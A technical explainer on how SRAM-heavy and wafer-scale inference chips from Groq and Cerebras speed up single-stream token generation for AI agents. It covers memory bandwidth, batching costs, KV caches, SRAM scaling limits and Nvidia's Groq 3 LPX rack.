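# SRAM-Heavy and Wafer-Scale Inference Chips and the Serial Speed of AI Agents

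## How a language model produces text and what sets the speed of one stream

SRAM-heavy and wafer-scale inference chips run language models from memory built into the chip itself. (Inference means running a trained model.) The best-known designs come from two American companies: Groq, whose chips Nvidia now also sells, and Cerebras, which makes a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer. These chips generate a single piece of text many times faster than the graphics processors, or GPUs, behind most AI services. But each chip has little memory, so one large model fills many chips or several wafers.

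The speed of a single stream matters more now that language models work as agents. An agent carries out a long task by itself. It might write code, run it, read the error and try again, and most of these steps have to happen in order. The way a model produces text explains why a single stream is hard to speed up and why operators often choose not to.

### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are on average somewhat shorter than a word. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in a stack of layers. To produce a token, the computer runs a forward pass, which takes the latest token through every layer in order. Each layer has an attention step, which relates that token to the ones before it, and a feed-forward step, which multiplies the result by large tables of weights. The last layer outputs a probability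 for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the software picks one.

The next pass takes the new token as input, so it cannot start until that token has been generated. A faster chip shortens each pass, and several chips can share the work within a pass, but an answer of a thousand tokens still takes a thousand passes in a row. Speculative decoding can reduce that number: a smaller model predicts several tokens ahead, and the main model checks them in one pass. The main model's passes still run one after another. One such sequence of passes, for one user or one agent, is called a stream.

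The model can process all the tokens in a prompt in parallel in one pass, because they all exist from the start. Engineers call this reading phase prefill and the writing phase decode. *How fast can an LLM go?*, a blog post, gives back-of-envelope estimates of both for a Llama 3 model with about 70 billion parameters on two Nvidia H100 GPUs. Reading a prompt of 1,024 tokens takes 37 milliseconds. Writing 1,024 tokens, with 64 streams running at once, takes 13 seconds, about 350 times as long.

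Input and output prices also differ, though by less. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

### What has to move for each token

Decoding a single stream is slow mainly because all the weights must move from memory to the arithmetic units for each token. In the example, the weights occupy 69 gigabytes at one byte each, and moving them takes the two H100s 10.3 milliseconds. The arithmetic, roughly two operations per weight for each token, would take only about 0.035 milliseconds. Prefill uses each transfer of the weights for a thousand tokens.

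High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is dense memory stacked beside the processor; an H100 has 80 gigabytes of it. SRAM sits inside the processor and is far faster, but each bit takes up much more silicon. A typical GPU has only about 100 megabytes of on-chip memory, while a model's weights take up 10 to 100 gigabytes, according to *WaferLLM* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which describes software for running models on a Cerebras wafer. By the time the GPU reaches the last layer, newer data has overwritten the first layer's weights, so it must load the weights from HBM again for the next token. Groq and Cerebras avoid that traffic by keeping the weights in SRAM.

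Many of the largest models also reduce the work per token by using a mixture-of-experts design, in which the feed-forward steps consist of many separate blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The weights a token uses are called the active parameters. According to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. The amount of arithmetic per token depends on the 49 billion, but the hardware must store all 1.6 trillion. How much it must read in one pass depends on the number of streams, because a single stream uses only a few experts while a thousand streams together use nearly all of them.

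To produce each token, the chip must read the KV cache as well as the weights (Stratechery, *The Inference Shift*, 2026). Attention uses intermediate results from every earlier token, called "keys" and "values", and recomputing them for each new token would be wasteful, so the system stores them in this cache. The cache grows with each token, and every stream has its own.

In the Llama example, the cache takes 164 kilobytes per token, or about 250 megabytes for a stream of 1,536 tokens. An agent with 100,000 tokens of files, tool output and its own notes would need 16 gigabytes, as much as all 64 short streams together, and only five such agents would fit on the two GPUs. Newer designs store much less per token. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX and used to work on Google's AI chips, estimates that Gemini 3.1 needs only about 1.7 kilobytes per token (Solmaz, 2026, *Write-up of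 Reiner Pope's Lecture*). The estimate is rough because Pope works backwards from the context length at which Google's price goes up and assumes 100 billion active parameters.

### Why operators run many streams together

The weights take 10.3 milliseconds to arrive whether one stream uses them or 256 do. Operators therefore advance many streams together, each by one token per pass, and the number of streams in a pass is the batch size. Only the caches add up. So long as reading takes longer than arithmetic, the time for one pass is:

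time per pass = (weights + batch size × cache per stream) ÷ memory bandwidth

Together, the two H100s can read 6.7 terabytes per second. Suppose the pair rents for $6 an hour, a round figure for illustration. The middle row below is the blog post's case, and the other two are calculated with the same formula.

| Batch size | Time per pass | Speed of each stream | Total of all streams | Cost per million tokens |
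|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 ms | 96 tokens/s | 96 tokens/s | $17.30 |
| 64 | 12.75 ms | 78 tokens/s | 5,018 tokens/s | $0.33 |
| 256 | 20.0 ms | 50 tokens/s | 12,800 tokens/s | $0.13 |

Going from one stream to 64 makes each token about fifty times cheaper and slows each stream by less than a fifth. Almost anyone paying for GPUs would accept that tradeoff. Going from 64 to 256 is less attractive, because the cost per token falls by another 60 percent but each stream loses more than a third of its speed.

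The speed of one stream nearly doubles from the last row of the table to the first, while the price rises by a factor of more than 130. This pair of GPUs cannot give a stream more than 96 tokens per second at any price, because it cannot read the weights any faster. The price also has a minimum, because the chip must read each stream's own cache however large the batch is. In this example, that costs about six cents per million tokens. Pope makes the same point about a hypothetical "slow mode" for patient customers, which would not be much cheaper than normal service.

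These figures all assume ideal conditions. *How fast can an LLM go?* compares its estimates with published benchmarks and finds that most real systems reach 20 to 50 percent of the theoretical performance.

The time spent on arithmetic grows with the number of streams in a batch, but the time spent delivering weights does not, so at some batch size the two are equal. In smaller batches, the arithmetic units are partly idle. Solmaz cites Pope's rule of thumb that, ignoring the caches, this batch size is about 300 times the ratio of total to active parameters, whatever the size of the model. A ratio of eight gives 2,400 streams, though in practice operators run two or three times the number the rule gives. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has a ratio of about 33, the rule gives nearly 10,000 streams. A provider with few customers or a laboratory that wants a handful of very fast agents cannot fill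 such a batch.

Pope also offers an explanation for the usual pace of 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second. A server starts a new pass about every 20 milliseconds, whether or not the pass is full, because a GPU takes roughly that long to read its entire HBM once, and going slower would gain nothing.

### Throughput, speed and copies

Pope's round numbers for one rack of GPUs are 2,000 streams and 64 passes per second. With those numbers, the rack produces 128,000 tokens per second in total, of which each user gets 64.

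The large number is throughput, the total over all streams. The small one is per-stream speed, which determines how soon a given answer is complete. If each stream belongs to one working agent, the 2,000 is the number of copies. (A copy here means one working agent, not a separate set of weights. One loaded set of weights, called a model instance, usually serves many copies.) While all the copies are writing, throughput equals the number of copies times the per-stream speed, so the same throughput can come from many slow agents or a few fast ones.

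An operator can use more GPUs either to run more streams or to speed up each one. Loading a second model instance on a second pair of H100s doubles the throughput and the number of copies but leaves every stream as slow as before. Spreading the first instance over all four GPUs instead shortens every pass, because each GPU fetches a quarter of the weights at the same time as the others. In Pope's account, the time to fetch the weights falls in proportion to the number of GPUs on one fast network. The GPUs must then exchange results within every layer, which uses up part of the gain. He et al. write that adding GPUs does not reduce the response time of a single query, but that is too strong as a general statement, since even the pair in the example is quicker than a single H100 would be.

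### How fast ordinary services are

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, measures per-stream speed from the customer's side. It counts the tokens that arrive per second after the first piece of the response, so the measurement excludes waiting and prefill.

By this measure, the large models run at a few dozen to about a hundred tokens per second. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* puts Anthropic's strongest generally available model, released in November 2026, at 103. Its *GPT-6 Astra* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, at 45 to 49, depending on the effort the user requests, and its *GPT-6 Astra vs. GPT-5.6 Sol* puts the older GPT-5.6 Sol at 68. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 runs at 78, and Claude Opus 5 at 53 according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. These speeds are roughly what one would expect from Pope's 20 milliseconds per pass.

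These numbers can change with how busy the servers are and how large a batch the operator runs, so a difference of a third between two models means little. The comparison that gives 68 for GPT-5.6 Sol gives 54 for GPT-6 Astra, but Artificial Analysis' Korean page on GPT-6 Astra gives 71. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic said Fable 5.2 generates tokens up to 30 percent faster than its predecessor, Fable 5.1. The measured gap is closer to 50 percent, since Artificial Analysis found at most 69 tokens per second for Fable 5.1.

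Ordinary services reach much higher speeds with lighter models. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 350 tokens per second for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite before its launch. Customers can sometimes pay more to run a large model faster. According to Franzen, Fable 5.2 has a fast mode that runs at up to 2.5 times the normal speed for double the price. Anthropic has not disclosed its method, but Pope thinks such offers rely mainly on smaller batches. If so, they have the same speed limit as the top row of the table.

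A faster stream also doesn't guarantee a faster result. Fable 5.2 writes about twice as many tokens per second as GPT-6 Astra. But at their highest settings, Fable takes 44 minutes for an average task in Artificial Analysis' main set of tests and GPT-6 Astra takes 19, because Fable writes about five times as much text.

### What a tenfold faster stream would change

A task that requires generating ten million tokens, each depending on the ones before it, takes 46 hours at 60 tokens per second and under five hours at 600. Running a hundred more copies of the model at 60 tokens per second would not finish that task any sooner, though the copies could complete a hundred other tasks of the same length in those 46 hours.

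Whether the shorter wait is worth paying for is debatable. Stratechery argues that speed matters mainly when a person is waiting for the answer, and that an agent working overnight can tolerate the delay but needs room for context and history, which slower, cheaper memory can supply. This seems right for a job that only has to be ready by morning. It is less convincing for a long chain of work in which each result determines what to try next, as in much research, because a slow stream delays every later step, even if nobody is waiting.

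What changes if one agent's stream runs ten times faster? What does its owner give up in money, the number of agents running, or the model size and context length the hardware can hold?

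## Why keeping weights in on-chip memory makes a stream faster

On a GPU, reading the weights takes so long that dividing their size in bytes by the memory bandwidth gives a fair estimate of the time per token. On a chip with much faster memory, other steps take a noticeable share of the time, so the estimate has to include them.

### The shortest possible time per token

Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, a theoretical study from Nvidia's research division, combine three quantities:

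time per pass = max(bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth, operations ÷ compute rate) + communication delay

The bytes are the weights and caches, as in the earlier formula, and the operations are multiplications and additions. Only the larger of the two times counts, because a chip can fetch the next weights while it multiplies by the current ones. The communication delay, which is the time chips spend waiting for one another's results, is added to that larger time. Without speculative decoding, the total is also the shortest possible time per token.

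Real systems are slower than the formula predicts, because it assumes perfectly timed memory reads and no software delays. The programmer zeux (2024), in *LLM inference speed of light*, got within about 10 percent of the theoretical speed on a consumer GPU, but reports that larger GPUs such as the H100 are harder to keep busy. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026), single streams of models with seven to eight billion parameters used 81 percent of the memory bandwidth of an L4, a GPU with slow memory, but only 27 percent of an H100's. The paper attributes the gap to a short delay each time the server's CPU launches a step of the computation on the GPU. Faster memory shortens the reads but not this delay, so the delay takes up a larger share of each pass.

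### Arithmetic intensity

The number of operations a computation performs for each byte it moves is its arithmetic intensity. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026), in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, give the formula for multiplying two tables of numbers, which is most of what a language model does. In decoding, one table holds K × N weights and the other holds K numbers for each of B streams. If every number takes up b bytes, then:

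arithmetic intensity = (2 × B × K × N) ÷ (b × (B × K + K × N + B × N))

The numerator is the number of operations, with one multiplication and one addition per weight for each stream. The denominator is the total bytes of the input, weights and output. In small batches, the weights take up far more bytes than the input and output, so the ratio is close to 2B ÷ b. For a table of 8,192 by 8,192 one-byte weights, the ratio is 2 operations per byte with one stream and 126 with 64 streams.

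Dividing a chip's compute rate by its memory bandwidth gives the number of operations it can perform for each byte it reads. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or about 590 operations per byte. A single stream needs only two operations per byte, so the arithmetic units are busy about 0.3 percent of the time, and making them faster would not speed up the stream. Keeping them fully busy takes about 295 streams, which agrees with Pope's rule of thumb of 300 for a model without experts.

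Batching raises the intensity for the weights but not for the KV caches. zeux calculates the effect for Command-R, a 35-billion-parameter model from Cohere with an unusually large cache. With 4-bit weights and 100,000 tokens of context, a pass reads about 20 gigabytes of weights and 65 gigabytes of cache, so attention takes roughly three quarters of the time. Many newer models shrink the cache by letting several parts of the attention step share the same keys and values. This also raises the intensity, since the chip uses each cached number several times.

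Even so, decoding rarely comes close to the intensity of 590 that a GPU could handle. Davies and colleagues calculate that decoding 32 streams has an intensity of about 42 for Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters and about 90 for DeepSeek-V3.

*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the 64-bit compute rate of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Newer models that reason at length before answering make this gap a bigger problem, because they spend more of their time in decode. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of many kinds of AI chip, concludes that memory now determines performance more than arithmetic does.

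### Four chips compared

The table gives the manufacturers' figures for memory, and the last two columns are calculated from the others. A petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations per second.

| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | Compute rate | Operations per byte to keep arithmetic busy | Time to read the whole memory once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB HBM | 3.35 TB/s | 2.0 petaFLOPS (8-bit) | 590 | 24 milliseconds |
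| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB HBM | 22 TB/s | 35 petaFLOPS (4-bit) | 1,600 | 13 milliseconds |
| Groq 3 LPU | 0.5 GB SRAM | 150 TB/s | 1.2 petaFLOPS (8-bit) | 8 | 3.3 microseconds |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB SRAM | 21,000 TB/s | 15.6 petaFLOPS (16-bit) | 0.74 | 2.1 microseconds |

The two GPUs need milliseconds to read all of their memory once, and the two SRAM chips need microseconds. If a model fills most of a chip's memory and a pass uses the whole model, the last column is the shortest possible time for that chip's part of the pass.

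Advertised compute rates often assume sparsity. A model is sparse if many of its numbers are zero. Some chips can skip the zeros, and their makers count the skipped operations as if the chip had done them. Cerebras advertises 125 petaFLOPS for the WSE-3, but Xie and colleagues point out that this assumes seven out of every eight numbers are zero. For a dense model, one without many zeros, the rate is 15.6 petaFLOPS. For the previous wafer, the WSE-2, ServeTheHome lists 75 petaFLOPS with sparsity, while *Theseus*, a study of wafer-scale chip design by Zhu, Xue and colleagues (2024), gives 7.5 petaFLOPS for large matrix multiplications.

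Nvidia does this too, on a smaller scale. Its specifications for the H100 list 3,958 teraFLOPS at 8 bits, twice the dense rate. For Rubin, it advertises up to 50 petaFLOPS in its 4-bit format, while Lockwood's reference notes on the chip list 35 petaFLOPS for ordinary matrices.

The number formats also differ, so the ratios in the fifth column are not strictly comparable. A 4-bit weight takes up half a byte, so one stream gives Rubin four operations per byte instead of two. Rubin therefore needs about 400 streams to keep its arithmetic units busy, only a third more than the H100, although its ratio is nearly three times as high.

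With one-byte weights, a single stream can use 6.7 of the H100's 1,979 teraFLOPS, 44 of Rubin's 35,000 and 300 of the Groq chip's 1,200. On the WSE-3 it can in theory use all 15,600, because a stream performs two operations per byte of weights read and the wafer needs only 0.74 to keep its arithmetic units busy. On paper, running one stream at a time on the wafer loses no total throughput, because a second stream would double the arithmetic, which already takes longer than reading the weights.

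A wafer is much bigger than a GPU, so comparing them chip to chip is misleading. The WSE-3 covers 46,225 square millimetres, about 54 times the largest area that chipmakers can normally print as one chip. Xie and colleagues suggest comparing what roughly a million dollars buys, which is one wafer, 16 GPUs or about 50 Groq 3 chips. Sixteen Rubin GPUs would have 4.6 terabytes of memory and 352 terabytes per second of bandwidth. The wafer has about 60 times that bandwidth and about a hundredth of that memory. The Groq chips would have 25 gigabytes of memory and 7,500 terabytes per second of bandwidth.

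### Where the bandwidth comes from

HBM sits beside the processor, so everything the processor reads from it has to enter through connections along the processor's edge. Ma and Patterson list 2,048 data pins for each stack of HBM4, the newest generation, and eight stacks for each Rubin GPU, which makes about 16,000 pins in total. Designers can run the pins faster or add stacks, but the edge of the chip has limited room.

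On the WSE-3, the memory is spread among the arithmetic units. According to Lockwood, the wafer has about 900,000 small cores, each with 48 kilobytes of SRAM, for a total of the 44 gigabytes in the table. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* cites an estimate of 1.4 gigahertz for the wafer's clock. At that rate, 21 petabytes per second comes to about 17 bytes per core in each clock cycle. That is a modest amount for one core, but the total is very large because all 900,000 cores read at the same time.

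A core gets this speed only from its own small piece of memory. Software therefore has to spread the weights over the wafer so that each core multiplies by the weights it already holds. The intermediate results, which are far smaller than the weights, then travel from core to core.

Groq's chips also keep weights in on-chip memory. One chip has less than a hundredth of the wafer's bandwidth, but Nvidia sells them in racks of 256. Each rack has 128 gigabytes of SRAM and 40 petabytes per second of memory bandwidth, nearly three times the memory of a WSE-3 and almost twice the bandwidth.

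### A model with a trillion parameters

A mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes. If 32 billion of those parameters are active for each token, generating a token in a single stream requires reading 16 gigabytes of weights and performing about 64 billion operations.

At the bandwidth of one Rubin GPU, reading the weights for each token takes 0.73 milliseconds, and the arithmetic takes less than 0.002 milliseconds. If reading time were the only limit, the GPU would generate nearly 1,400 tokens per second. An H100 would need 4.8 milliseconds to read the same weights, which would limit it to about 210 tokens per second. At the bandwidth of a WSE-3, reading them takes 0.76 microseconds, nearly a thousand times less than on Rubin.

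None of these chips can hold 500 gigabytes, so the model has to be split across several. If each chip holds successive layers, only one chip works on the stream's token at any moment, and the total reading time is the same as if one chip held the whole model. Splitting each layer across several chips shortens the reading but adds communication. Either way, the KV cache must also be read. If it were as large per token as the Llama model's, 100,000 tokens of context would double the amount to read.

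On the wafer, arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights. At 15.6 petaFLOPS, 64 billion operations take 4.1 microseconds, which would still allow more than 240,000 tokens per second. Using the advertised 125 petaFLOPS would cut the arithmetic time to half a microsecond and wrongly suggest that reading is still the bottleneck.

No real system comes close to such speeds. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) puts Cerebras' WSE-3 systems at about 2,000 tokens per second on the largest models, or 500 microseconds per token. For the newer version of the wafer, Cerebras claims about 2,000 times the memory bandwidth of a Rubin GPU, but at most 30 times the per-stream speed of GPU systems. Nearly all of the 500 microseconds must therefore go to something other than reading weights and multiplying by them.

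### Why there is so little SRAM

SRAM takes up a lot of silicon because a standard cell uses six transistors to store one bit. A cell of DRAM, the kind of memory in HBM, needs one transistor and a tiny capacitor. Manufacturers can also stack DRAM chips, up to 16 high in HBM4. But SRAM responds quickly, and chipmakers can build it right next to the arithmetic units with the same process.

IEEE Spectrum (2025) reports that the densest SRAM presented in 2025 by Intel and TSMC, which makes Cerebras' wafers, stores 38.1 megabits per square millimetre. The largest chip that a lithography machine can print in one piece measures 858 square millimetres. Filled with nothing but this SRAM, and so with no room for arithmetic, it would hold about 4 gigabytes. A single stack of the previous generation of HBM holds 36 gigabytes, according to Xie and colleagues. The trillion-parameter model would fill more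 than 120 of these SRAM chips.

The density is lower still in a working processor. Xie et al. estimate that SRAM occupies half of the WSE-3. Its 44 gigabytes would then have a density of about 15 megabits per square millimetre, less than half of the record. This is probably partly because the memory is divided into 900,000 small blocks, each of which needs its own circuits for finding and reading data.

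For decades, each new manufacturing process made SRAM cells smaller, but this shrinking has almost stopped. The six transistors in a cell have to balance one another, and random manufacturing variations make smaller transistors differ more. If the transistors are badly matched, the cell can lose its bit.

WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported that TSMC's SRAM cell measures 0.021 square micrometres in both its 5-nanometre process and N3E, one of its 3-nanometre processes. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 3nm Node*, the cell in the original 3-nanometre process is about 5 percent smaller than in the 5-nanometre process, while logic circuits became 1.6 to 1.7 times as dense.

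The 2-nanometre generation improved SRAM density slightly. IEEE Spectrum reports a gain of 12 percent for TSMC and up to 23 percent for Intel. Lapedus, in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, gives 10 percent for TSMC, with the cell still at 0.021 square micrometres, so the gain must come from the circuits around the cells. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* had earlier reported a smaller cell of 0.0175 square micrometres, but the same overall density. A 12 percent gain would only take a wafer from 44 to about 49 gigabytes, so Xie et al. exaggerate only a little when they write that SRAM scaling "basically stops dead" after 5 nanometres.

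Cerebras' products show the slowdown. The first wafer, made with a 16-nanometre process, had 18 gigabytes of SRAM. The second, at 7 nanometres, had 40. The third, at 5 nanometres, has 44, a gain of 10 percent, although the number of logic transistors grew by about half. In August 2026, Cerebras (2026) announced the WSE-3 Turbo, which doubles the bandwidth to 43.2 petabytes per second but still has 44 gigabytes of SRAM. It is essentially the same wafer with more power and twice the clock speed, which lets every core read its memory more often without adding room for weights.

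Growth in DRAM capacity has slowed as well. Ma and Patterson expect quadrupling the capacity of a DRAM chip to take more than ten years, up from three to six. They also find that the price of a gigabyte of HBM rose 35 percent between 2023 and 2025. But HBM starts from a far higher capacity, and Ma and Patterson consider chips with only SRAM insufficient. They write that language models soon outgrew the SRAM of both Groq and Cerebras, and both companies had to add external DRAM. Davies and colleagues likewise conclude that designs based on DRAM produce more tokens per dollar and per watt. These authors work for Google and Nvidia, whose main AI chips use HBM. Still, their argument about capacity follows from the figures above, and it concerns a system's total output, not the speed of one stream.

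The remaining way to add fast memory without giving up arithmetic units is to stack it on top of the chip. According to Xie et al., Nvidia plans to bond extra layers of SRAM onto a later Groq chip, the LP40. Cerebras intends to stack DRAM on its wafers, but ServeTheHome reports that this won't happen until the CS-6, the system after the one due in 2027.

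## Groq: hundreds of small chips on a fixed schedule

A Groq chip has only a few hundred megabytes of SRAM, so a large language model needs hundreds of chips. The chips exchange results many times for every token, and the waiting could easily take more time than the fast memory saves. To avoid this, Groq left out the circuits that schedule operations while a program runs. Its compiler, the software that turns a model into machine instructions, works out in advance the exact clock cycle in which each piece of data will move.

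Jonathan Ross, a former Google engineer who helped invent its AI chip, the TPU, founded Groq in 2016. *Think Fast* (Abts, Ross and colleagues, 2020), a paper at the computer architecture conference ISCA, presented Groq's first chip, then called a tensor streaming processor. Groq now calls its chips language processing units, or LPUs.

### Inside one chip

Most processors adapt to delays as they occur. Caches keep copies of recently used data near the arithmetic units, arbiters decide which of two competing requests goes first, and many chips reorder instructions to fill idle time. These features make programs faster on average, but they make it hard to predict how long any single step will take. For example, reading a number takes longer if it isn't in the cache.

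Groq's chip has one pool of SRAM, and the compiler chooses where in it to store each number. The chip has no caches, arbiters or reordering hardware.

Groq's chip also has an unusual layout, with vertical strips that each do one job. Some strips store data, some multiply matrices, some do simpler arithmetic and some rearrange numbers. An ordinary multi-core chip instead repeats the same core, each with its own arithmetic units and instruction control. On Groq's chip, data moves sideways across the strips, one step per clock cycle, while instructions travel up each strip and meet the data there. Abts and colleagues compare this to an assembly line, with the strips as workers and the moving data as the conveyor belt.

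Multiplying by a model's weights takes four steps:

1. Memory strips release a block of weights, which travels to a matrix strip and stays there. The chip can fill all its matrix units, which hold 409,600 weights, in under 40 clock cycles.
2. Another memory strip releases the input, a row of up to 320 numbers.
3. The matrix strip multiplies the input by the weights as it arrives and sends the result onward.
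4. An arithmetic strip applies the next operation to the passing result, and a memory strip stores the outcome.

The result of one operation can go straight into the next without a detour through memory. For this to work, data and instruction must reach the same place in the same cycle. The compiler calculates the time for each instruction with a simple sum:

time in cycles = height of the strip + cycles the operation needs + distance to the next strip

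Each strip has 20 tiles, and an instruction moves up one tile per cycle, so the first term is 20. An operation that needs 5 cycles and sends its result 10 steps away would take 35 cycles, or 39 nanoseconds at the chip's clock rate of 900 megahertz. If an instruction would run before its data arrives, the compiler inserts a command to do nothing for a set number of cycles. Abts and colleagues suspect this command is the most common instruction on the chip.

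The compiler must plan 144 queues of instructions in this way. In return, the circuits that control instructions take up less than 3 percent of the chip. The first published test used ResNet-50, an image classifier small enough for one chip. The chip processed 20,400 images per second, one at a time, about four times the speed of the GPUs and other AI chips in the comparison. Those chips get much of their speed from large batches, which Groq's chip did not need.

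### One schedule for many chips

In most computer networks, messages queue at switches and an overloaded receiver signals the sender to pause, so a message's delay depends on other traffic. *A Software-defined Tensor Streaming Multiprocessor for Large-scale Machine Learning* (Abts, Kimmell and colleagues, 2022) extends the compiler's schedule to the network to make that delay predictable.

Cables connect the chips directly, and each chip can pass on data meant for another, so the system needs no separate switches. The compiler gives every transfer a route and a time. One chip runs a send instruction in a particular cycle, and the other runs a receive instruction in the cycle when the data arrives. The data carries no address, because both chips already have the schedule. A receiver cannot signal the sender to pause, so the compiler must make sure that no chip gets more data than it can hold.

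This plan requires the chips to stay synchronized, but each has its own clock, and the clocks drift apart. Neighbouring chips therefore exchange counter values every 256 cycles. To measure the delay on a cable, one chip sends its counter value, the other returns it, and the first compares it with its current value. In 100,000 measurements on each of seven cables within a server, the delay averaged about 217 cycles, or about a quarter of a microsecond at 900 megahertz, and always lay between 209 and 228 cycles. One chip's clock serves as the reference, and the others adjust their counters to match. During long programs, an instruction also makes each chip pause briefly to resynchronize.

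A server in this system holds eight chips, each connected by cable to the other seven. The largest configuration has 10,440 chips and more than two terabytes of SRAM, and data can get from any chip to any other in less than three microseconds.

The fixed schedule helps most when several chips split a layer between them, which is called tensor parallelism. In a technical post, Nvidia divides the time for each transfer into two parts:

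transfer time = delay before the first bit arrives + amount of data ÷ bandwidth

With a large batch, the second part dominates. With a single stream, the chips exchange only a few kilobytes at a time, so the first part dominates, and splitting a layer over more chips can add more time than it saves. On ordinary networks, the first part includes choosing a route, getting both ends ready and settling conflicts with other traffic. Groq's compiler does all of this before the program starts. It also lets a chip send the first 320 bytes of a result while it is still computing the rest.

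### From Llama 2 to the Nvidia deal

Groq became widely known in 2023 and 2024, when it demonstrated Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model running at 240 to 300 tokens per second in a single stream. It then offered Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model from the French company Mistral, at up to four times the speed of other services.

The comparison overstated Groq's speed advantage over GPUs, because the other services had tuned their GPUs for low cost. Patel and Nishball (2024) estimated in *Groq Inference Tokenomics* that a server with eight H100s could run Mixtral at about 280 tokens per second per stream, or nearly 420 with speculative decoding. Nobody sold such a service, because providers saw no market for tokens at ten times the price. Groq ran the same model on 576 chips and was about to start serving three streams at a time on them.

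Even so, Patel and Nishball found that Groq's components cost less per token than those of a GPU server set up for speed. But they found that a GPU server set up for throughput produced roughly ten times as many tokens per dollar of components as Groq's system.

Groq then fell behind. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) report in *Nvidia* that the company never shipped its second chip because the links between chips could not reach their planned speed of 112 gigabits per second. Its 2020 chip, made with a process that was already old then, had to compete with much newer GPUs.

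In December 2025, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired most of its team for about $20 billion. Techzine's *Nvidia’s Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* (2026) names Ross and Groq's president, Sunny Madra, among those who joined Nvidia. Nvidia did not formally buy the company. Patel and colleagues argue that this simplified or avoided approval by regulators, who would probably have blocked an outright purchase because of Nvidia's market share.

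Groq still provides AI services and now plans to run Nvidia's version of its own technology. The deal has also led to a lawsuit. *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal* (Downing, October 2026) reports that former engineers accuse the board of handing Nvidia both the LPU and the team that built it, while keeping billions of dollars from other shareholders.

### The Groq 3 LPU and the LPX rack

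Nvidia presented the first product of the deal in March 2026, less than four months later. It could do so because Groq had already designed the chip, the Groq 3 LPU, also known as the LP30. Patel and colleagues write that Nvidia had no part in the design. More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* (2026) finds that the LP30's architecture is the same as or similar to that of Groq's first chip.

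| | First Groq chip (2020) | Groq 3 LPU (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | 14 nanometres, GlobalFoundries | 4 nanometres, Samsung |
| SRAM | 230 MB | 500 MB |
| 8-bit operations per second | 750 trillion | 1,200 trillion |
| Bandwidth to other chips, both directions | 0.48 TB/s | 2.5 TB/s |
| Chips per rack | 72 | 256 |

The links between chips improved the most, by a factor of about five. SRAM only doubled, and the chip cannot calculate with numbers shorter than 8 bits, so a model needs twice as much memory as it would in the 4-bit format of Nvidia's GPUs. ServeTheHome's *Decoding the Future of Inference At NVIDIA* reports that the LP35, due in 2027, will add the 4-bit format. The LP40 is to follow in 2028 with NVLink, the network that connects Nvidia's GPUs. According to Patel and colleagues, the plans for the LP40 also include extra DRAM bonded to the chip, with only slightly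 less bandwidth than SRAM.

Nvidia can produce the LPU without making fewer GPUs, because the chip is made on Samsung's process and uses no HBM. TSMC's most advanced factories and the makers of HBM, which Nvidia's GPUs depend on, cannot meet demand.

The rack, called the Groq 3 LPX, holds 256 chips with a total of 128 gigabytes of SRAM. The production version that Patel and colleagues describe has 16 trays of 16 chips. Each chip links directly to the other 15 in its tray and to one chip in each of the other trays, so data can reach any chip in the rack in at most two hops. The rack also contains 12 terabytes of ordinary DRAM, which is much slower than the SRAM but can store KV caches. For larger models, operators can connect more than 1,000 LPUs across several racks, according to CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU Into New Data Center Racks*.

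### Dividing each layer between GPUs and LPUs

Nvidia sells the LPX as an addition to its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs. The two racks can work together in three ways. In the simplest, the GPUs process the prompt, and the LPUs then generate the whole answer. In another, the LPUs run the small model that predicts upcoming tokens in speculative decoding, and the GPUs check its predictions.

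The arrangement for very large models splits every layer in two. Engineers call it attention-FFN disaggregation, where FFN stands for feed-forward network. Patel and colleagues trace the technique to two earlier systems, MegaScale-Infer and Step-3. For each token, the racks repeat these steps in every layer:

1. The GPUs read the stream's KV cache from HBM and compute attention.
2. They send the result, a list of a few thousand numbers, to the LPUs that hold the experts chosen for this token.
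3. The LPUs run those experts, whose weights are already in SRAM.
4. The LPUs send the combined result back to the GPUs, which begin the next layer.

The split follows from how the two parts use memory. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* does the arithmetic for DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 61 layers. Each expert has three tables of 7,168 by 2,048 weights, or 44 million weights. A layer has 256 experts, or 11.3 billion weights. Altogether, the feed-forward steps contain 669 billion weights, 97.7 percent of the model. At one byte each, they would fill more than five LPX racks.

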